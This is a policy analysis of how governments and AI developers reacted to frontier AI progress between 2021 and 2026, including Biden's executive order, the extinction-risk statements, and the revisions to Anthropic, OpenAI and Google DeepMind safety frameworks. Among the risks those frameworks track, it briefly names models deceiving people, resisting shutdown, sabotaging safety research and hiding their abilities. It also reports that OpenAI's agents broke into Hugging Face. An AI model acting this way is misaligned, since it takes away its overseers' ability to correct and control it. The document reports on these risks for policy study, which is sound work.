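Officials had started work on AI before ChatGPT, and some of what followed would have happened without it. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and most of the 88 AI bills of 2022 were in Congress before the launch. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI risk framework in January 2023, but Congress had ordered it in a law that took effect two years earlier. Crediting ChatGPT with everything that came after November 2022 would overestimate g, the sensitivity of policy to a signal.

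Some governments could also react quickly because they already had a relevant law or a draft of one. Without either, they would have needed years. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT about four months after its launch, using a privacy law that had applied since 2018. EU negotiators could add rules for general-purpose models to a bill they were already negotiating.

In early 2023 almost no rules applied specifically to frontier developers, so a first declaration, testing body or reporting duty was a visible change, and many of these first steps were easy to take. By the time of o1, several countries had taken the easy steps, and going further meant harder choices such as mandatory audits. Some rules also cover new models automatically. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations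 to train it, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. The Act places duties on GPT-5's developer, but these don't appear in a count of new measures.

This can explain part of why policy changed little in Europe after 2024. It doesn't explain why policy changed little in the United States, which had no federal statute of this kind, so a further step would have been easy to see.

### The reasoning models

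OpenAI gave o1-preview to paying ChatGPT users in September 2024 and released the full o1 in December. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, including an index of mathematics tests, and reasoning models were apparently the cause. Somebody who used ChatGPT to draft emails would have noticed little change beyond a pause before the answer, because the greatest improvements were on problems that most people, including most legislators, never ask about.

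California's SB 53 is the clearest exception to the lack of new rules, since the governor signed it nine months after the full o1 came out. But it revived an effort that predated reasoning models. The state legislature had passed an earlier frontier AI bill in August 2024, before o1-preview appeared, and the governor vetoed it that September.

The timing of o1's release makes it a poor test of how governments respond to capability gains. It arrived around a US presidential election, and the winner, who had promised to cancel his predecessor's executive order on AI, took office within weeks of the full release. Either a weak signal (S) or low receptiveness (P) would produce the same lack of response, and we can't distinguish between them using the American record. Europe had no comparable change, but its governments were under their own pressure to loosen rules.

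Hatz and colleagues concluded from their survey that it was reasonable to expect more substantial jumps in support for regulation as AI advanced. They ran no third wave, so support may have jumped again in 2024 without their recording it. If it did, few new constraints on frontier developers followed. The safer inference is that a gain on benchmarks has little effect on policy unless people outside the field can see what has changed. They can see this without using the model themselves, as when the US government reacted to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of its hacking ability.

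### Whether GPT-4 was the real trigger

OpenAI released GPT-4 only 104 days after ChatGPT, and the main measures of 2023 came after both. Governments may have been responding to GPT-4's jump in capability, with ChatGPT getting the credit because it came first. The second survey of local officials can't settle this, because it also took place after GPT-4's release. The tweets and the estimates of user growth all date from before GPT-4, so they show that ChatGPT alone attracted enormous attention, but not that this attention alone would have led to an executive order or a summit.

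The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are best treated as one episode. This weakens the claim that governments reacted to a trivial technical step, but it adds little support for the idea that policy follows capability. If GPT-4's capability gain moved governments in 2023, o1 should have moved them again, because its gain was larger on the ECI and proportionally similar in time horizon. A forecaster who still wants to predict policy from capability has to assume that governments became much less sensitive or much less receptive within two years. Under that assumption, the size of the next capability gain is a poor guide to the size of the response.

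## What policy followed the 2023 warnings of extinction risk

Governments adopted most of their 2023 measures on frontier AI after two public warnings. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. Both warnings came after GPT-4 and were partly a reaction to the same releases that had caught governments' attention, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether that autumn's measures were a response to the warnings, the products or both.

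### What the signatories asked for

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

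The letter also lists longer-term measures, including dedicated AI regulators, tracking of both highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks, auditing, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Besides extinction, its concerns include losing control of civilisation, propaganda and the automation of jobs.

The letter is dated 22 March. By 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on it, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later reached 31,810. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that someone had maliciously added false names before the launch, and that not all signatories agreed with everything in the letter.

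On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of three leading developers (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) and two of the most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Professors from Chinese universities also signed. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

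The statement names no measure, deadline or responsible body. Its preamble lists only the aims of opening up discussion and making it widely known that many experts took these risks seriously. Governments and companies could therefore endorse it without changing their behavior.

### The sequence of events

The table shows days from 29 March, when the press reported the pause letter, and from 30 May. The levels are on the 0 to 5 scale.

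| Date in 2023 | Event | Days after the letter | Days after the statement | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | US Senate hearing | 48 | 14 days before | 0 |
| 21 July | White House voluntary commitments | 114 | 52 | 2 |
| 26 October | Britain announces a safety institute | 211 | 149 | 2 |
| 30 October | G7 code of conduct | 215 | 153 | 2 |
| 30 October | US Executive Order 14110 | 215 | 153 | 3 |
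| 1 November | Bletchley declaration | 217 | 155 | 1 |
| 1 November | United States announces a safety institute | 217 | 155 | 2 |

The extinction statement can't have caused the Senate hearing, which took place two weeks earlier. The pause letter may have contributed, since one of the three witnesses, the psychologist Gary Marcus, had signed it. But the main witness was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He told the senators that government intervention would be "critical", as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*. The opening remarks in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) concern disinformation, inequality and the exploitation of personal data. At least four senators supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and Altman discussed how to license AI programs, but Congress created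 neither the agency nor the licences.

The White House also began work on the voluntary commitments before the extinction statement. In early May, officials met the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic and told them to return within a month with ideas for rules. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of White House deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, recounts how his office then worked with the companies on a text they might accept. In July, seven companies promised steps such as outside testing before release. These included Meta, whose leaders had not signed the statement. Some critics called the commitments toothless, and officials replied that this was what they could get in a month.

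The G7 group of large democracies took a similar approach. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May, about ten days before the extinction statement, and published a voluntary code of conduct for developers on 30 October. The White House commitments and the G7 code both include a model copying itself among the risks developers should consider. Neither warning mentions this risk, so officials probably took the idea from specialists who test models.

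### Britain's summit and institute

The clearest sign of influence comes from Britain. On 26 October, less than five months after the extinction statement was published, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted it almost word for word in a speech at the Royal Society and credited it to hundreds of leading AI experts, LBC reported. In the same speech he announced what he called the world's first AI safety institute and proposed a global expert panel, according to The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023). He used the statement's warning to justify creating the institute.

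Even so, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that extinction was not a risk to lose sleep over at that point and called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. The institute also grew out of a £100 million taskforce on large AI models that the government had announced in April, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement. The statement therefore explains how Sunak argued for the institute better than it explains why Britain had one.

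The summit at Bletchley Park is more likely to have been a direct result of the statement, because the government announced it on 7 June, eight days after the statement. But such a short gap also suggests that some of the planning came first. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned problems of control, but did not use the word "extinction". The declaration placed no duties on developers.

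The US government announced its own institute during the summit and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes technical standards. Both institutes needed a company's consent to test its model before release. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile opinion piece, objects to the US institute's links with Paul Christiano, a researcher who had given a 50% chance of doom once AI reached human level. Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. His appointment shows that people with such fears could get government posts, but it isn't evidence that either warning led to the institute's creation.

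### Who shaped the US order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. According to accounts of its origins, ChatGPT and deepfakes did much to bring it about. Diamond, a CNN reporter, describes a meeting in early April at which an aide wowed Biden by having ChatGPT turn a Supreme Court ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song. The meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs.

*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" and had found more to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. Biden thought that the government had acted too late on social media and wanted to move faster on AI. The article describes months of meetings but mentions neither warning.

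Reed himself had similar fears. According to the profile, a spring meeting with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and his colleagues strengthened Reed's belief that AI could leave people unable to tell what was real. Harris had signed the pause letter, so its supporters did reach the White House. But he and his colleagues talked about voice cloning, attacks on computer code and the failure to control social media. Reed said that officials worried about homemade bioweapons and were "just as worried about what scammers can do".

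People concerned with catastrophic risk also helped to write the order. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, acknowledged that RAND had helped draft it. A RAND spokesperson said the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duties for developers. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican opponent of the order, collected these reports in a letter demanding details from Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had given Congress in September 2023. This overlap does not necessarily show RAND's influence, since the official testified only six weeks before the signing and may have known what the order would contain.

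Cruz also objected to the funding for this work. He said Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI. Some of these connections predate ChatGPT. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and hired Ben Buchanan, an academic from a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy largely funded, to help with AI policy. Buchanan replied that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner accepts that such ties don't prove that donors dictated anyone's views.

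RAND's drafting is therefore the best-documented way that concern about catastrophic risk reached the text, and it did not depend on a public letter. The letters may still have made officials more willing to accept RAND's suggestions, but the accounts of the drafting contain no direct evidence of this.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) placed its main duties for developers on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large models with broad uses that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition's three examples are helping non-experts make weapons such as biological ones, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception, which is close to the fear behind the extinction statement.

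Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to require, within 90 days, that companies developing such models report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protect it from attack;
- who holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model), and how they secure them;
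- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company has done about them.

Until NIST issued guidance, the reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, so a company that had run none had no results to report. The order also gave the government no power to stop a release. The order therefore rates a 3 on the scale.

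Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days.

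The model threshold was so high that, on Epoch AI's estimate, even GPT-5, released nearly two years later, would have been about a third below it. Commerce could have lowered the threshold, but the order initially did more to prepare for future models than to constrain the ones in use.

Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines on safe development and red-teaming. The Energy Department had the same time to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Commerce had to write guidance on watermarks and propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the policy database AGORA, classifies the order as applying mainly to government. A count of its tasks would therefore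 greatly overstate the burden on frontier developers.

Some agencies did more than the order required. The Treasury was one, according to a contributor to a first-year review by Brookings, a Washington think tank. But the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued that earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act for tangible supply and production crises, and that the act gave Biden no authority for some of the order's provisions. A court challenge could have weakened those provisions even without a change of president.

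### Whether the warnings crowded out present harms

Critics feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Fortune (2023) summarised a Politico investigation into fellows funded by Open Philanthropy who worked for senators leading on AI. Critics worried that a focus on long-term risk would divert Congress from rules that would bind technology companies sooner. In Britain, experts objected that Sunak's approach put speculative catastrophes ahead of real harms, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. Some also distrusted the executives who had signed the extinction statement. On the day it appeared, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

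Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, answered in the press release that societies could address immediate risks, such as misinformation and malicious use, while preparing for later ones. The US record mostly supports him. Executive Order 14110 opens by citing the risks of fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs. It led to rules in March 2024 on how federal agencies use AI that affects people's rights or safety, according to the Center for American Progress. Labour and civil rights groups had pressed the White House to cover such harms.

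Legislation also gives little sign that the warnings diverted attention from present harms. Few state AI bills were about frontier models, and in 2025 Congress passed a law against non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes. The criticism fits the Bletchley summit better, because its organisers chose to concentrate on frontier models. To show that this choice displaced action on present harms, critics would need to identify a measure that Britain would otherwise have adopted.

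### Requests and results

| What the signatories wanted | Result by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| A six-month pause by all labs | None |
| A government moratorium if labs refused | None |
| Regulators dedicated to AI | Testing institutes in Britain and the United States, with no power over developers |
| Tracking of capable models and computing power | US reporting duties above set thresholds |
| Watermarks on AI content | An instruction to Commerce to write guidance |
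| Independent audits | US duty to report companies' own test results |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | No new US federal law |
| Extinction risk as a global priority | A declaration recognising possible catastrophic harm |

The pause letter's central request, a six-month pause, failed completely. Musk, its best-known signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, before the six months were over. The policy that most closely matched the letter's requests was the tracking of models and computing power, although experts had proposed similar measures before the letter. Congress passed no law on frontier models, and the White House was still seeking a national standard from it in December 2025 (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025).

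The speed of the response is one reason to find this record encouraging. Seven months after the pause letter, the US government had ordered developers of the largest models to report on them, 28 countries were discussing catastrophic harm, and two governments had founded bodies to test for it. Both bodies still exist in 2026, under new names. If the extinction statement was meant to open up discussion, it succeeded, at least in Britain.

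Nearly everything in the sequence was voluntary, which supports a more sceptical reading. The one binding measure, an executive order, lasted less than 15 months before President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. A RAND paper from April 2024, which Cruz quoted, had warned that this could happen and recommended that Congress consider something more permanent. A later president can also restore such measures quickly, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that an order from 2026 contains some similar tasks.

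These readings are compatible, because acting without new legislation made the responses both fast and fragile. According to the profile of Reed, the collapse of a privacy bill in 2022 had convinced people in Washington that Congress could not keep up with technology, so the work moved to the White House, which could act alone. Sunak likewise needed no new law to found an institute or host a summit. After a similar warning, a forecaster should expect leaders to respond within months using the powers they already have, and the survival of much of that response to depend on who holds office next.

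## How developers' safety frameworks were adopted and then loosened

In a safety framework, an AI developer commits in advance to a level of protection once a model reaches a given level of danger. The leading developers adopted such frameworks in 2023 and 2024, when their models were still below most of the danger thresholds, and rewrote them as the models came closer. The revisions show how well such commitments last when the company that makes them also bears the burden of keeping them.

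### How a framework works

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first framework and has changed the most. Anthropic (2026) describes its principle as an if-then commitment: if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company must introduce stricter safeguards. For chemical and biological weapons, the steps are:

1. Name the danger, in this case a model that helps somebody make and use such a weapon.
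2. Set a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts it at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to cause catastrophic damage.
3. Test whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. If it has, apply the promised safeguards. These include classifiers (software that detects and blocks dangerous questions and answers), limits on who can get an exemption, and protection of the model's weights against theft.
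5. If the safeguards aren't ready, hold back training or release until they are.

Testing models for dangerous capabilities turned out to be harder than Anthropic expected. In May 2025 the company applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that covers biological weapons, without knowing whether its models had crossed the threshold for requiring it. The models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models tend to come out before such studies finish.

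An if-then rule needs evidence clear enough to show whether its condition has been met. When the evidence is unclear, the company has to decide how to treat the case. Anthropic chose to be cautious here and said the burden on its operations was reasonable.

### Adoption and the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of developer safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published its own on 19 September that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It rated models from low to critical on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that rating was below critical.

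Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* summarises the framework's "critical capability levels", which covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined afterwards. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The commitments score 2 on the 0 to 5 scale because they created no penalty for breaking them.

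At most twelve of the twenty signatories seem to have met the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, but it cites a version from May 2025, so some of them may have published late. Adoption then stalled. In early 2026, Williams and Freund still counted twelve such developers in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision

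OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks three areas instead of four: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It keeps only the High and Critical levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

OpenAI's revised framework no longer includes persuasion as a tracked area. According to Fortune (2025), critics objected that OpenAI had made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The revision also added Safeguards Reports, which describe a model's protections and assess how well they work.

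The most disputed addition concerns competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI said that it would first:

- confirm that the risk landscape had really changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

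OpenAI itself judges whether it has met each of these conditions except the public announcement. The condition on overall risk may also be weaker than it looks, because once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, a company can argue that a second one adds little risk. It could use that argument to justify a large reduction in safeguards just when total risk is high.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

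A dispute over the revised framework began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch, although the company had no definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists the resulting safeguards, which included training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and using automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

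These measures mainly protect against people who misuse the model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework also required protection against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group said OpenAI did not appear to have added these safeguards before release. It alleged that OpenAI had breached California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

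OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report released with the model had clarified it.

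OpenAI may have intended this reading from the start. But it published the clarification together with the product that benefited from it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the clarification explained the old rule or replaced it with a weaker one. A company can therefore loosen a framework without revising it, and comparing published versions won't reveal the change.

### Google DeepMind's revisions

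Google DeepMind's framework has mostly become stricter. Version 2 came out on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit, and Google DeepMind (2025) linked it to the Seoul commitments. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the new version covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

Version 3 of Google's safety framework, from September 2025, added the risk that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down or modifying it, and the risk of "harmful manipulation" by highly persuasive models (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier. Because the two developers moved in opposite directions on the same danger, it is hard to explain both revisions by better evidence alone.

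Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, strengthened security against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, considers it an improvement overall, but calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgement.

According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Google DeepMind also takes competitors into account, believing that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. This is true of most protections against model theft, since a thief can steal a similar model from the least secure company.

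### Anthropic's revisions up to 2025

Anthropic's early revisions both tightened and loosened its policy. Version 2.0, from October 2024, added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also required the company to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on a fixed set of tests.

Version 2.0 also doubled the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic had missed the old deadline by three days, and it acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). If a model became able to copy itself and survive without human help, version 2.0 called for more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, rather than automatically triggering stricter safeguards as version 1.0 had.

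Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that someone seeking help with a biological weapon would be more likely to bypass a model's safeguards than to steal the model. That is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 and had to meet it.

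### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) began with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and dropped this commitment, which had lasted 29 months, about twice as long as Biden's executive order.

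| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | No training or release until risks are acceptable | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Future safeguards | Required levels for two steps beyond current capabilities | Specified for the next step only |
| Security against state-backed thieves | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
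| Automated AI research | A safety case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, with a safety case as a recommendation for the industry |
| Dangers named | Included nuclear and radiological weapons, with cyber operations under assessment | Removes these and adds sabotage by AI systems |
| Reports | On a model's capabilities and safeguards | On overall risk, every three to six months, including some models in internal use |
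| Outside review | Expert input | A public review, but only for very capable models and heavily redacted reports |

Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain ASL-3 whatever its competitors did. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals. One goal was to build an internal method at least as good at finding ways past its weapons classifiers as the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early.

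Two of the removals are harder to defend. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model did not cross the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework abolished that threshold. The company did not abandon the subject, since it had already started publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, but it no longer had to make a safety case when a model reached that level.

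Version 3.0 also removed the references to cyber operations without giving a reason. Yet Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability later alarmed the US government. A framework covers only the dangers its developer lists, and the developer may choose the wrong ones.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy always had an exception for competitors, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew.

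| Document | Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic 2.0, 2024 | A competitor passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards and would press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements under the conditions above |
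| Anthropic 3.0, 2026 | Anthropic has a significant lead | It delays as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Anthropic 3.0, 2026 | All close competitors have strong safeguards | It delays as needed until its own are at least as good |

Before version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if a competitor was careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stricter ones only if it is clearly ahead or every close competitor is careful. It promises no delay in a tight race with one careless competitor, which is when a forecaster would most want to know what it will do.

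The condition on competitors is demanding, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose five companies are close behind and each has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards. If these chances are independent, the probability that all five have them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Companies copy each other, so the probability could be higher. But Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each company's safeguards, and it admits that it will often lack enough information to judge them.

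Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Later revisions narrowed the related threshold for automated research. If progress without AI tools would have slowed to half its old pace, and the tools double it, overall progress only returns to the old pace. Under version 3.4, the model has then not crossed that threshold, even though AI has doubled the speed of research. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, while in this example progress may continue as before.

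Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This could spread cheap improvements through the industry, but expensive ones would still need a law or a company willing to pay for them when its competitors don't.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

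Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to do so. Governments had also moved slowly, and their priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for future models. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

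Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. Williams and Freund add that when crossing a threshold triggers very costly safeguards or a pause, a company has a reason to deny that it has crossed it.

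Critics reply that developers abandoned the commitments as soon as they became hard to keep. Anthropic's account partly supports this. The company kept ASL-3, which it could manage, and dropped commitments that it expected to be very burdensome or impossible to meet. It also said that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue, had not yet arisen. Anthropic thus ended the pledge in anticipation of the burden, before the pledge had forced a pause.

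Whether this was a betrayal or a sensible correction depends largely on what Anthropic would have done under the old policy. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that the company would ever have paused, and they preferred that it state its limits honestly rather than make a promise it would break. But some people had understood the pledge as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments. Admitting to a high risk in a report while defending the model's release would probably have less effect.

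They also worried that companies with frameworks modelled on Anthropic's would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and usually decides what to redact. If the underlying problem is that competitors aren't bound by the same rules, they argued, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds every developer.

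### Revisions later in 2026

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026. Version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public report, but allowed it to show the full report to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. The policy now adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where it hasn't promised to, which restores some of the old language but not the obligation to pause.

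OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said the break-in was not its only reason for tightening safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that it introduced monitoring designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the monitoring's computing overhead at about 20%.

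That is a substantial burden, so it counts against the view that developers always retreat when safety becomes burdensome. OpenAI also applied its highest rating when the evidence supported it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, named the company's new model Astra as the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards.

In November, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by six weeks. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using newly trained models for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wanted to slow development and hoped to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to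 pause nine months before the delay, which Amodei did not attribute to any specific safety risk. A forecaster who relied on the text of Anthropic's framework would have overestimated the company's caution under the early versions and underestimated it under the latest one.

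## Frontier AI laws in California and other US states

Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his much stricter SB 1047 in September 2024. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, while the White House and some members of Congress have tried to override state laws.

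### What changed between the two bills

Both bills apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order. They differ mainly in what they require of developers. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the enacted text of the later law, reproduced in *SB 53* on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
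|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models that also took over $100 million of computing power to train; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models above the threshold, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Testing | Tests for critical harm before release, with records that let others repeat them | A published approach to assessing risk, and a summary of results at release |
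| Release | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No limit beyond the developer's own framework |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and every copy the developer controls | No duty |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; the state could seek damages | No duty of care; the state can seek penalties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
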